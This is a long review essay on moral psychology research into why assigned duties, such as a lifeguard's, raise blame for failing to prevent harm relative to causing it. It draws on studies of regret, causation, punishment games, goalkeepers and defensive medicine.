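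The pattern for blame also appears outside online samples. In *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, Hamilton and Sanders surveyed random samples of residents of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. Respondents read four stories about wrongdoing in an organisation, in which a subordinate or mid-level authority acted independently, went along with colleagues or obeyed an order. They held the wrongdoer most responsible when he acted independently or was an authority, and they excused authorities less than subordinates.

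Random samples of city residents are a much better guide to public opinion than groups of students. But respondents who blame a mid-level manager more for joining in wrongdoing may or may not blame him more for failing to stop it. If rank increased blame equally for both, the gap between acts and omissions would not change.

### Family ties without acts

Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found that participants thought worse of someone who neglected a relative than of someone who neglected a stranger. Participants also thought worse of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative than of someone who did the opposite.

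These results are good evidence that people judge doing nothing more harshly when there is a tie. They don't measure omission bias, because the researchers compared omissions with each other and with acts of helping, but not with harmful acts.

Another invented example shows why this matters. Suppose people give a stranger 60 for injuring someone and 20 for failing to prevent the same injury, a gap of 40. They give the victim's brother 45 for failing to prevent it. If they give him 60 for causing the injury, his gap is 15. If they give him 85, his gap is 40, the same as the stranger's. If they give him 95 because they consider it especially terrible to attack a sibling, his gap is 50. His gap changes only with the rating for causing the injury, since the rating for his omission is 45 in all three cases.

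The last possibility is quite plausible for families. Neglectful parents outrage people, but so do parents who beat their children. A study that reports only the outrage at neglect can't show the size of the gap between the two.

Julia Marshall and colleagues asked children and adults in several countries whether parents, friends and strangers have to help someone in need. Younger children generally said that all of them did. Older children and adults tended to say that parents had the strongest obligation and strangers the weakest. So people seem to learn as they grow up that strangers don't always have to help.

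That finding suggests an experiment. If an assigned duty shrinks the act-omission gap because people think strangers have less of a duty to help, then roles should make little difference to a five-year-old who thinks that everyone must help, and more difference to a ten-year-old. To test this, children would have to judge harmful acts as well as failures to help. They would also have to answer a question about blame, since a child can believe that someone ought to help without blaming them when they don't.

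### Role responsibility across studies

A meta-analysis can test whether roles matter by comparing studies in which the person had some responsibility for the victim with studies in which they had none. The published meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, examined role responsibility among several possible moderators, which are features that change the size of an effect. The results for these moderators were at first inconclusive because different statistical models gave different answers. After adjusting for the small number of studies, the researchers found some indication that role responsibility mattered, and similar indications for whether people judged themselves or others, the type of outcome, and the design of the study.

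The models in the earlier poster by Yeung and colleagues gave different results on the effect of responsibility. One article often contributes several results, which tend to be alike because the same researchers used similar stories. A model that ignored this grouping found no significant effect. A model that included it found stronger omission bias when the person had no clear responsibility for the victim, the same direction Haidt and Baron reported.

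The poster also used a third method, MetaForest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and then measures how much scrambling each feature worsens their predictions. Responsibility was the second most useful feature, after whether the same people judged both versions. MetaForest can detect patterns that simpler models miss, but a high rank doesn't show that responsibility caused the difference.

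This evidence is weaker than an experiment that assigns roles at random, because the studies differ in many other ways. Researchers who wrote stories about responsible people may also have chosen more serious harms, or asked each participant about both versions. Thirteen articles are too few to separate these possibilities reliably. The poster's figures were also preliminary, since its overall estimate was much larger than the published one.

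In the meta-analysis, whether the person knew the victim made no significant difference in either model, and MetaForest ranked familiarity as the least important feature. Yeung and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't support the classic findings, and it seems to conflict with Haidt and Baron's results on friends and strangers. Closeness may affect omission bias only when it brings a duty, which would reconcile the two. A colleague you recognise from the lift is familiar, but you may owe him no more than you owe a stranger. There is too little data to confirm this explanation, and the meta-analysis may have missed a real effect of familiarity.

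### Replications

There appears to be no published direct replication of Haidt and Baron's experiments. In a poster, Yeung and colleagues called for one with a large enough sample. The basic omission effect has more replication support, as a public atlas of replications lists one successful replication, by Jamison and colleagues, of the 1991 work by Spranca and colleagues. This gives more confidence in the stranger's half of the comparison, but it doesn't show whether a role changes the result, because John had no special duty in either study.

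A useful replication would include a designated protector alongside the friend and the boss. It could compare a lifeguard, a strong swimmer with no assigned duty, and the pool's finance director, who has rank but no duty to watch the water. If the gap between acts and omissions shrank only for the lifeguard, the assigned duty would be the likely reason. If it shrank just as much for the finance director, status would be a better explanation.

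The experimenter would also have to control what readers infer about the person's motives. Readers may assume that a sunbather who stands still while a child drowns has frozen, but some will suspect that a trained lifeguard who does the same wanted the child to die. They would then blame him for malice, and the result would look like an effect of his duty. It would help to tell readers why each person did nothing and to ask them afterwards what they thought the person intended. Jamison and colleagues' participants thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, even though the stories were meant to keep intention the same, so a sentence about motive may not be enough.

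DeScioli and colleagues found that, on average, participants did not judge the omission worse than the matching act for any of the twelve offences, whichever they read first. If readers blamed a lifeguard more for watching a child drown than for pushing the child in, that would depart from the usual pattern. It would also be the only result that critics couldn't attribute to ratings reaching the top of the scale.

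## Why an assigned duty raises blame for inaction

Ruth, a lifeguard on shift at a public pool, is answering a text message when an eight-year-old boy slips under the water. Martin, a sunbather and strong swimmer, is sitting just as close and looking at his own phone. Neither notices. A teacher walking past pulls the boy out, and he spends a week in hospital.

Most people would blame Ruth a lot and Martin very little, although they behaved the same way. Haidt and Baron's experiments suggest that roles make a difference but don't settle why. Psychologists' work points to at least five explanations. Ruth's duty might make her inattention look like a cause of the boy's injury, or it might add to her blame directly, whatever people think about causes. Her inaction might also stand out because lifeguards normally act, suggest that she is a bad person, or be easier to prove than Martin's.

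More than one of these explanations could be true. Most of the experiments behind them didn't involve protectors, so applying them to Ruth takes some extrapolation. But each implies that changing a particular detail of the story should change how much people blame her, so experimenters could tell them apart.

### Seeing the omission as a cause

Most of the students who judged John's silence less harshly in the tennis story also thought that it caused less of the harm, but their moral judgment of him may have shaped their view of the cause. People see conduct as more of a cause of harm when they condemn it. In a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke, participants held a speeding driver more responsible for causing a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was going to hide an anniversary present.

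Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided this problem by asking about events that nobody would condemn. In one story, a cord hanging out of a driver's car knocks a rock off the road and down a cliff. In the matching story, the rock is already about to fall and the cord would block it if the driver slowed down, but he keeps going. Twenty people read stories like these and saw no moral difference between the acts and the omissions, but they still saw a large causal difference. On a 7-point scale where lower numbers meant a bigger causal role, the acts averaged 1.80 and the omissions 3.79.

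Another 20 people read versions in which a climber fell instead of a rock, and the driver was rushing five dying people to hospital. The average causal ratings were 2.27 for the acts and 4.20 for the omissions, a difference about the same size as before. Cushman and Young concluded that people generally see acts as more causal than omissions, and that this habit carries over into their moral judgments.

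Two further experiments tested this. In one, 500 people read about harms such as a burglar knocking a barrel into a bystander or letting it roll into him. Participants rated the act more wrong than the omission when somebody got hurt. When the burglar meant to cause harm but nobody got hurt, the difference disappeared, as expected if it depends on causation. The differences in this experiment were small, less than a third of a point on a 7-point scale.

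The other experiment compared wrongness with punishment. If one drunk driver hits a tree and another kills a child, many people think they behaved equally wrongly but would punish the second much more, because she caused a death. If people punish according to causation, the difference between acts and omissions should be larger for punishment than for wrongness. The difference was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. Cushman and Young caution that participants may have been copying the law, which punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

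None of these stories gave anyone an assigned duty. To explain Ruth's case, a duty would have to make an omission look more like a cause. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, explain how this could happen using the example of plants that died because nobody watered them. Everybody failed to water the plants, but it seems absurd to say that everybody caused their death.

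Handfield and colleagues cite *Cause by omission and norm*, a 2017 paper by Paul Henne, Ángel Pinillos and Felipe De Brigard, as evidence that people use norms to pick out which omissions count as causes. When plants die because neither you nor Bob watered them, and only Bob had promised to, people tend to see his failure as more of a cause than yours because he broke a promise. Rules have a similar effect on how people see acts. When two people take the last two pens from a cup, people see the one who wasn't allowed to take a pen as the bigger cause of the shortage.

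Everyone at the pool, including Martin and the people queuing for ice cream, failed to notice the boy before the teacher did, but only Ruth's failure broke a norm. People may therefore single out her failure as the cause of his injury and blame her much as they would blame someone who had actively harmed him.

An experimenter could test this with a version in which Ruth texts for the same ten minutes and nobody gets into trouble. She would have caused no harm, so if causation were the whole explanation, people would blame her about as little as Martin. That seems unlikely. A parent who saw both of them on their phones would complain to the manager about Ruth but not about Martin.

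Causation could still explain why people blame Ruth more when the boy ends up in hospital than when he doesn't. But the evidence that duties affect causal judgments is open to the same objection as the tennis study, since people might call Bob a cause because they already blame him for breaking his promise. The pen example is closer to neutral because hardly anyone cares about a pen, but taking one without permission is still a small wrong.

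### Blame that comes directly from the duty

Willemsen and colleagues studied how rank affects blame for actions, not how a duty to protect affects blame for omissions, but their experiment suggests that a role can add to blame directly. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician even when their causal ratings of the two didn't differ significantly. In the harmful version, participants who thought a man had caused more of the harm also tended to blame him more (the correlation was 0.61 for the manager and 0.73 for the technician).

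The manager's causal rating was just as high when he let the technician decide, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that participants thought he could have stopped the technician, and so saw his failure to intervene as another cause of the harm. A technician usually has no right to overrule a manager. If the researchers are right, a role affects blame partly through causation, because people use it to judge whose intervention would have made a difference.

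In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) treat obligation as a distinct part of how people arrive at blame. In their path model, people work through a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

1. Did something happen that violates a norm? A boy nearly drowned at a supervised pool, so people look for someone to blame.
2. Did a person cause it? If a freak wave had swept the boy under, people might be upset but would have nobody to blame. With an omission, such as letting someone die, the description already implies that a person was involved.
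3. Did the person do it intentionally? Ruth didn't mean to miss the boy, so people don't ask about her reasons for letting him sink. They ask whether she should have prevented it and whether she could have.
4. Did the person have an obligation to prevent it? Ruth did, because she was on shift.
5. Did the person have the capacity to prevent it? This includes both being able to foresee the danger and being physically able to stop it. Ruth knew that children get into trouble in pools, and she could have looked up and reached the boy in seconds.

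People blame Ruth because she had both the obligation and the capacity to act. Martin had the same capacity but no obligation to watch the water, so people don't need to consider how well he swims. Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because it usually takes less information to judge. Knowing someone's job may be enough to tell what she should have done, but judging what she could have done requires facts about her knowledge, skills and equipment.

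The sequence is different if Ruth sees the boy and keeps typing. Her inaction is then intentional, and people ask what her reasons were. They may think she was justified if she was sending an ambulance crew directions to another injured swimmer, but they will blame her severely if she was gossiping. If Martin sees the boy and keeps typing, people ask for his reasons too, and gossip is no better an excuse for him. On the path model, Ruth's job should therefore make a very large difference to blame when both of them miss the boy and a smaller one when both of them ignore him.

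Some difference would probably remain, because a role also affects which reasons are good. Martin could say that he thought the lifeguard had seen the boy, but Ruth couldn't, because she was the lifeguard.

This prediction distinguishes the path model from the causal explanation. If Ruth's duty raises blame only by making her omission look like a cause, it's less clear why the duty would matter more for a distracted lifeguard than for a callous one, since both broke the same duty and the boy suffered the same injury.

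Malle and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence about obligation, because most experiments use stories in which the person obviously has one. Most of the evidence they cite again concerns rank. In a 1986 paper, V. Lee Hamilton reported that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur. Malle and colleagues also mention similar effects of position when it was unclear who had caused the harm, and when someone had to answer for another person's conduct.

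The path model itself has better support. In one set of experiments, participants read about bad events and could ask anything they liked before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intentions once they knew a person was responsible. They usually asked about reasons next if the act was intentional. When it was unintentional, they often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but they also asked about the background and other people who might have been involved. In a related experiment, participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each kind of information, and their choices followed the same pattern.

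Another experiment began with sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants rated how much Eric was to blame. They took longer to revise that rating if they then learned that he had a reason for breaking her arm than if they learned that he could have prevented it. This suggests that people treat intentional and unintentional harms differently. But these experiments mostly didn't separate whether someone should have prevented a harm from whether they could have, so they don't show how much each contributes to blame.

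### What people think it is fair to punish

Handfield and colleagues ran an economic game that gives more evidence that people's beliefs about obligations affect how they treat omissions. The players, mostly students in Melbourne, could lose real money. In one version, five players took on different roles in each round. One could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Two others could then press a green button to give the victim the money back. This cost 40 units, which they shared if both pressed. A fifth player, unaffected by any of this, could propose taking money from anyone who had pressed red or had failed to press green. The victim had to approve the punishment and shared its cost with the fifth player.

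Pressing red was a harmful act and failing to press green was a harmful omission, so players could punish both in the same round. They proposed punishing both in a little over a third of the rounds with harm, acts alone in 11% to 15%, and omissions alone in 5%. In nearly half of the rounds they punished nobody. When they punished, they tended to take more from the people who had acted. But of the 110 players who ever proposed a punishment, 86 proposed one for an omission at least once, which surprised the researchers.

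After the game, 51% of the players said it was fairer to punish pressing red than failing to press green, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. These answers predicted how the players had punished. The researchers estimated that a player who most strongly favored punishing the act would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while one who thought the two equally fair would spend 0.6 more.

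If players punish omissions when they believe that the person ought to have helped, an assigned duty should increase punishment by giving more people that belief. The researchers suggest that their game may have created a role with such a duty, since it gave particular players the chance to repair the harm. But they didn't experimentally vary players' beliefs about fairness, and they asked about fairness only after the players had punished each other, so some players may have been justifying what they had already done.

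A second experiment, with 138 players, added questions about causation. Players agreed more strongly that pressing red had caused the loss (5.3 out of 7) than that failing to press green had (4.4). Neither this difference nor their views about fairness significantly predicted whom they punished, but with only 23 groups the experiment was too small to detect a moderate link with either. The game therefore provides only weak evidence for obligation over causation, and that evidence comes mostly from the larger first experiment, which asked about fairness but not causation.

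### Inaction as the abnormal choice

A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar road, taken for a change of scenery, will probably think "if only I'd gone the usual way". If he has the same accident on his usual road, he has no equally obvious alternative to wish for. In one experiment, most participants expected the driver on the unfamiliar road to feel worse. To explain results like this, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986) proposes that abnormal events provoke stronger reactions because people can more easily imagine the normal event that could have happened instead.

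*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) uses norm theory to connect many findings about action and inaction. In the earliest, two investors lose the same amount, one after switching shares and the other after keeping his. People expect the one who switched to feel more regret. If doing nothing is normal, switching is abnormal, and it's easy to imagine that the investor had left his money alone.

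But doing nothing isn't always the normal choice. In a 2002 study by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, a previous loss led people to expect action. The extra regret for acting shrank and sometimes reversed, so that people expected more regret from someone who did nothing. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the expectations attached to a role or situation can make action the normal choice. They distinguish three sources of normality: what the person usually does, what the situation calls for and what other people do. Each has its own effect on regret.

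Lifeguards normally watch the water, so it's easy to imagine Ruth looking up from her text message. Martin could have looked up too, but sunbathers look at their phones all the time, and his afternoon was ordinary until somebody pulled a boy out of the pool.

The evidence for this explanation concerns regret rather than blame. The driver on the scenic route may regret his choice more than the other driver, but it would be odd to blame him more for the accident. Handfield and colleagues also doubt that people would think an omission deserves more punishment just because it is rare. Abnormality might instead affect blame through judgments of causation. Handfield and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to see an omission as a cause if it was unusual, even when it broke no moral rule.

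Researchers could test this explanation with a story about a pool where all the lifeguards text all day, so that Ruth's inattention is normal. If people blame her because she did something unusual, they should blame her less at this pool than at one where her colleagues never touch their phones. If they blame her because she had a duty, her colleagues' behavior shouldn't matter much. Readers would need to be told that the rule against phones is still in force. Otherwise, they might conclude that the managers tolerate texting, and they could blame Ruth less because they think her duty is weaker.

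### Inaction as a sign of character

Martin may have a fairly innocent reason for ignoring a drowning boy, such as not understanding what he was seeing or being afraid of getting in the lifeguard's way. Ruth, the lifeguard, has fewer excuses, because her training taught her what drowning looks like and nobody else was supposed to go in before her. Her inaction therefore seems to reveal more about her character than Martin's does about his, and people may be blaming her for the kind of person she appears to be.

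Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, tested how people's views of someone's character affect their judgments of what that person does. In two London studies, each with 40 participants, people watched fictional players choose between more money with more electric shocks for a stranger and less money with fewer shocks. If a player did nothing, a default option took effect, so a player could harm the stranger either by pressing a key or by leaving the default in place.

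"Good" players required £2.43 of profit for each extra shock they inflicted, while "bad" players required only 40p. Participants had to work out from the players' choices which were good and which were bad. They did this well, and rated the good players much kinder. After each choice, they rated the player on a scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy.

Participants blamed players more for harming the stranger by pressing the key than by leaving the default in place. They also judged bad players slightly more harshly than good ones for the same choice, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance in the first study. The number of shocks and the amount of profit affected judgments of bad players more than judgments of good ones.

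But participants weighed the difference between acting and doing nothing about the same whether the player was good or bad. So people may blame someone more because they think badly of her, but there is no sign here that they become less lenient towards her omissions relative to her acts. The studies were small and could have missed a modest effect.

This result counts against one version of the character explanation, in which people decide that Ruth is a bad person and therefore stop caring whether she acted or failed to act. It doesn't rule out the version in which her duty makes her inaction reveal more about her character. The players in the experiment had no special duty to the stranger, and participants learned about the players' characters from a long series of choices, whereas Ruth's critics judge her on a single afternoon.

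To test the remaining version, an experimenter could tell some readers that Ruth had once jumped into a canal on her day off to save a stranger. This should reduce blame a lot if people blame her mainly because her text message suggests that she doesn't care about swimmers, and much less if they blame her because she owed the boy her attention and didn't give it. Many people would probably feel more sympathy for her and still think she should lose her job.

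The explanation seems more plausible when the lifeguard sees the child and does nothing. A lifeguard who misses the child because she is texting may be careless, but carelessness is very common and is little evidence that she is cruel.

### Inaction that others can prove

If an air traffic controller tells a pilot that the sky is clear when another plane is approaching, the plane's voice recorder captures the message. If she says nothing, there may be no evidence that she saw the other plane, or even that she was conscious. Handfield and colleagues use this example to explain a theory from *The omission effect in moral cognition*, a 2011 paper by DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban, that people condemn harmful acts more readily than harmful omissions because omissions usually leave no trace. Accusing someone is risky when others cannot check the accusation.

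According to Handfield and colleagues' account of the paper, the difference between acts and omissions becomes much smaller when the omission leaves a trace. People condemned an omission more if there was physical evidence of it than if the person simply let the time run out, even when the intentions were equally malicious. This is hard to explain if people care only about causation, because the evidence doesn't change what caused the harm.

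The paper concerned physical traces, but it is natural to infer that a duty has a similar effect. A rota with Ruth's name on it proves that she was supposed to be watching the pool at that time, while nothing proves that Martin was supposed to be doing anything. Ruth's accusers then only have to show that she didn't do her job, and they can point to the boy in hospital as evidence.

However, a rota doesn't show whether she was texting, was helping another child or had fainted in her chair. Her phone may settle the question if it shows she sent a message a minute before the teacher went in. A protector whose job produces records, such as a guard who has to sign a patrol log, should therefore be easier to blame than one whose attention leaves no evidence.

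The same theory would apply to a pool that also employs a lifeguard in ordinary clothes, known only to her manager, who misses a child just as Ruth did. Readers of the story know about her duty, so if duty is what matters, they should blame her as much as Ruth. If they care about whether others could recognise the failure, they should blame her less. An experimenter would have to rule out other reasons for excusing her, such as that no parent had relied on her.

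In Handfield and colleagues' game, everyone could see who had pressed a button and who hadn't, so omissions were as easy to prove as acts. The researchers think this may help explain why players punished omissions so often. Players still punished acts more, and ease of proof can't explain that difference.

People may also be lenient about omissions because punishing them is less efficient. If someone drops litter on a beach, punishing that person takes much less effort than punishing the dozens who walked past without picking it up. Appointing a beach warden changes this, since there is now one obvious person to hold responsible for not picking it up. To test whether people respond to such differences, the researchers varied how many players in the game had to act, and how many had to fail to act, for the harm to occur. Players spent about 0.6 units less on punishing someone who shared responsibility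 with another player than on someone who was solely responsible. That is about half the difference between acts and omissions, so the number of people responsible seems to matter, but not enough to explain why people are lenient about omissions.

### What would happen if Ruth had knocked the boy in

These explanations all suggest why people blame Ruth more than Martin for missing the boy. To see whether they also predict a smaller act-omission gap, suppose that Ruth and Martin each accidentally knock the boy into the deep end while hurrying along the poolside looking at their phones.

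In this version, Martin and Ruth have both obviously caused the boy's injury, so her job can't make her look much more like a cause than he does. If duties raise blame by making people look more like causes, they should raise it much more for Ruth's omission than for her act, and the gap in blame between the omission and the act should shrink. They should never reverse that gap, because it's hard to see how failing to notice a child could look like more of a cause than knocking him into the water.

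The path model also implies a smaller gap. Everyone has an obligation to look where they are going beside a pool, so Martin meets that condition for blame when he knocks the boy in, but not when he merely fails to notice him. Ruth meets it in both cases, because her job adds an obligation to watch the boy. At most, it also strengthens the obligation everyone has to look where they are going. The gap could reverse only if people thought a lifeguard's duty to watch was stricter than everyone's duty not to knock children into the water.

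If provability matters, the gap should also shrink, because Ruth's name on the rota mainly helps to prove her omission. When somebody gets knocked into a pool, there are usually witnesses, whoever does it.

Abnormality is harder to judge. Knocking a child into the water is abnormal for anyone, so it should attract a strong reaction in both cases. The reversals that Feldman and colleagues describe come from choices where either option could be reasonable, such as keeping or changing a plan after a loss. A lifeguard might face such a choice when deciding whether to clear the pool as a storm approaches. If lifeguards are expected to clear it, doing nothing could seem worse than clearing it, even if someone slips and gets hurt in the rush to leave.

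Character is the exception because a low opinion of the protector could raise blame for both action and inaction. A lifeguard who endangers a child by acting seems to betray her role at least as badly as one who endangers him by not looking. Siegel and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since participants judged bad players more harshly but gave the same weight to acting.

Haidt and Baron's finding that the gap is smaller for friends and bosses therefore counts somewhat against character as the main explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between causation, obligation and provability. Cases where these explanations predict different judgments are more useful, such as a shift when Ruth texts and nobody gets hurt. If people still blame her much more than Martin, they must be responding to something other than the harm she caused, and her duty to watch is the most obvious explanation.

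## Inaction judged worse than action, and its effect on protectors' choices

None of the experiments on friends, bosses and relatives clearly showed people blaming someone more for failing to prevent a harm than for causing it. The best-known experiment in which people judged inaction worse than action is about football coaches, and it mainly measured regret.

### The coach who changed nothing

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told 165 students at Leiden University about two coaches, Steenland and Straathof. In one version, both teams have just lost 4–0. For the next match, Steenland brings in three new players, while Straathof keeps the same team. Both lose again, 3–0. The students chose which coach would feel more regret. In the other versions, read by different students, both teams had won the earlier match 4–0, or the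 story didn't mention an earlier match.

After a win, 50 of 55 students chose Steenland, who had changed a winning team. With no earlier result, 41 of 55 chose him. After a defeat, which had made changing the team the normal thing to do, only 18 chose him and the other 37 chose Straathof.

In a second experiment, 75 students also rated how responsible each coach was for the final defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the teams had lost the previous match, Straathof was rated 5.2 and Steenland 3.2. When they had won it, Straathof was rated 2.9 and Steenland 4.6. With no earlier result, both were rated 4.0.

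These ratings are the study's closest measure of blame, because the students gave their own view of the coaches instead of guessing how the coaches felt. But Malle distrusts the word "responsible" as ambiguous, so a high score for Straathof did not necessarily mean blame.

Both coaches had the same job in every version, so the job alone didn't reverse the ratings. Participants expected Straathof, the inactive coach, to feel more regret only when he had a warning that something was wrong. A third experiment supports this, using amateur teams that had lost either to another amateur side or to one of the best professional sides in the country. After a loss to amateurs, 38 of 50 students thought the inactive coach would feel more regret. After a loss to professionals, which is little evidence that a team needs changing, only 27 of 50 did. If the same holds for protectors, inaction is more likely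 to be judged worse when a lifeguard has seen a swimmer struggling than when she has missed a quiet drowning.

Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, reused the coach story in three experiments. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6, where anything below 3.5 meant more regret for the coach who changed nothing. An earlier defeat moved answers towards the inactive coach every time, but not always past the midpoint. In an experiment with 303 Americans, the average after a defeat was 2.33 if both coaches usually liked to make changes and 3.20 if they usually didn't. In a preregistered experiment with 403 people, it was 2.08 when the coaches and their whole society favoured action. When both favoured leaving things alone, it was 3.78, so participants still attributed more regret to the coach who made changes. The shift is well supported, but a clear reversal mostly needs some other norm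 that also favours action.

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had already reported a different reversal, in which people looking back over their lives mostly regret what they didn't do. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2022 replication by Yeung and Feldman supported this pattern in three studies, with weaker effects, and failed to find it in another. Such regrets, like never having started a degree, have little to do with a protector's failure to act.

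### Why regret is a poor guide to blame

The driver on the scenic route might regret his choice more without deserving more blame. Feldman describes another example from Kahneman and Miller that separates regret from blame. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift and the man robs him. Of 138 people, 88% thought Jones would feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticise Smith more. Jones can torment himself over making an exception, while Smith seems to have invited trouble by picking up hitchhikers so often.

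Similarly, a lifeguard who dives in and injures a swimmer's neck might regret it for years, while the parents thank her for trying. Feldman warns against extending his results to other emotions, including blame, which he says might follow a different pattern.

There is some evidence that omission bias can reverse when others judge an outcome. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) reports that, in a 1994 study by Ritov and Baron, people judged a bad outcome worse when it came from inaction than when it came from action, if they had expected action. This is consistent with the claim about protectors, but people can judge an outcome to be worse without blaming anyone more for it.

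### Goalkeepers and doctors

A goalkeeper's job is to stop the ball, and standing still while it goes in looks like not trying. Bar-Eli and colleagues thought this might lead keepers to dive more than they should. They analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships and found that keepers dived left or right in all but 18. Keepers saved 14.2% of the kicks when they dived left, 12.6% when they dived right and 33.3% when they stayed in the centre.

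The 33.3% save rate for keepers who stayed in the centre is six saves out of 18, and all six came from the ten kicks that went to the centre. A better comparison accounts for how often kickers aim at each part of the goal. About 29% of all kicks went to the centre, so a keeper who always stayed there and saved 60% of those would save about 17% of penalties, compared with about 12% for always diving left and 11% for always diving right. But the 60% is based on only ten kicks and could plausibly be anything from 31% to 83%. That would put the save rate for staying between 9% and 24%, so staying may have no advantage over diving.

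This calculation also assumes that keepers choose without any clue about where the ball is going. Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, call that assumption unrealistic because some keepers respond to the kicker's movements. There is a hint of this in Bar-Eli and colleagues' data, where 56% of kicks went to the centre when the keeper stayed, compared with 27% when he dived. Perhaps the keepers who stayed had guessed that the kick would go to the centre, in which case other keepers couldn't expect the same success by standing still.

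Later work has mostly gone against a bias. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalysed the original data along with 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and concluded that Bar-Eli and colleagues were wrong. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, also concluded that jumping is not sub-optimal. FORRT's *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* lists their replication as "statistically successful but flawed", apparently because keepers jumped as often as before but this no longer looked like a mistake.

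The evidence about keepers' feelings is also limited. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 15 of 32 top Israeli keepers thought their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding a penalty. Eleven of those 15, about a third of all the keepers, would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre. The question was again about their own feelings.

Doctors often treat people who would be better left alone. In a study that the American Child Health Association published in 1934, doctors examined 389 New York schoolchildren who still had their tonsils and recommended removing them from 174. Other doctors examined the 215 judged healthy and recommended surgery for 99. A third group examined the remaining 116 and recommended it for 51 more.

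Fear of blame for doing nothing might explain this, but so might an unreliable diagnosis combined with a belief that nearly half of any group of children needs the operation. Doctors may also share a general preference for action. *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021) reports experiments in which people rated actions more favourably than inactions, mainly because they assumed that actions turn out better. But doctors don't always lean towards treatment. When Scott Aberegg and colleagues gave lung specialists written cases in 2005, more of them chose the worse option when it meant leaving things as they were than when it meant making a change.

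### Letting the clock run out

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, reported an online experiment, played for small sums of real money, in which a selfish split went through if a player did nothing. One player, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so both did worse than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

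When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the clock run out. That share rose to 51% when a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's payment. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49%.

The third players punished the omission less. In the first experiment, they deducted an average of 14.4 cents from takers who let the clock run out and 20.8 cents from takers who took 90 cents. After punishment, takers who let the clock run out had about 71 cents left, and those who took 90 cents had about 69.

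It's less clear that the takers had worked this out. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the players how much they expected most third parties to punish each choice, and the answers averaged 21 cents for the omission and 23 cents for the action. Given those expectations, letting the clock run out would have cost a taker about 3 cents. Some takers may have cared about the disapproval itself. Others may have hesitated because someone was judging them, and run out of time.

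In a follow-up to each experiment, the taker could get the split of 85 cents and nothing only by choosing it. The threat of punishment then made no significant difference to how often people chose it, and the third players punished it more than they punished taking 90 cents. This rules out the explanation that takers simply liked that split when under threat, but it doesn't rule out hesitation.

The owners rated running down the clock (4.4 out of 7) about as wrong as taking 90 cents (4.6), while the third players rated running down the clock (4.3) clearly less wrong than taking the money (5.5). The victim's family may therefore not show a protector who fails to act the leniency that strangers do.

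### What this predicts for protectors

The taker in the game had no duty to the owner, but a lifeguard has a duty to swimmers. If people blame her heavily for doing nothing, she can't avoid blame by holding back, so she should have more reason to intervene, even when intervening isn't the best choice. The game didn't test this. The taker chose between two ways of being selfish, whereas a protector usually chooses between trying to help and leaving things alone. Her choice should depend on how much blame she expects for intervening needlessly compared with missing a danger.

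Suppose a social worker has to decide whether to remove a child from home. Removing a child who was safe does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a child who then gets badly injured does 4. If p is the probability of injury at home, removal does less expected harm when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%.

The social worker may also weigh the blame she would receive. If she expects 5 units of blame for a missed injury and none for a needless removal, her threshold solves 9p = 1 − p and falls to 10%. She will then remove children with a 15% risk of injury, although on these figures they would be better off at home. A bystander may face the opposite incentive. If he expects 3 units of blame for interfering wrongly and none for staying out, he won't act until the risk passes 50%.

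Severe blame doesn't distort a protector's decision if it is proportional to the harm of each error. If the social worker expects 4 units of blame for a missed injury and 1 for a needless removal, her threshold for removing the child is still a 20% chance of injury. The prediction that protectors will intervene too often therefore depends on people blaming them too little for unnecessary action, as well as heavily for inaction.

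A caseworker can also protect herself from blame without changing what happens to the child. If she records that she visited on Tuesday and saw no bruises, the note helps her defend herself if something happens on Friday. Or she can leave the job, which removes the blame altogether but may hand the case to somebody less able.

David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania in 2003, when malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to get. They found that 93% said they practised defensive medicine, mostly by ordering extra tests, making referrals and doing other things that would look careful in court. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

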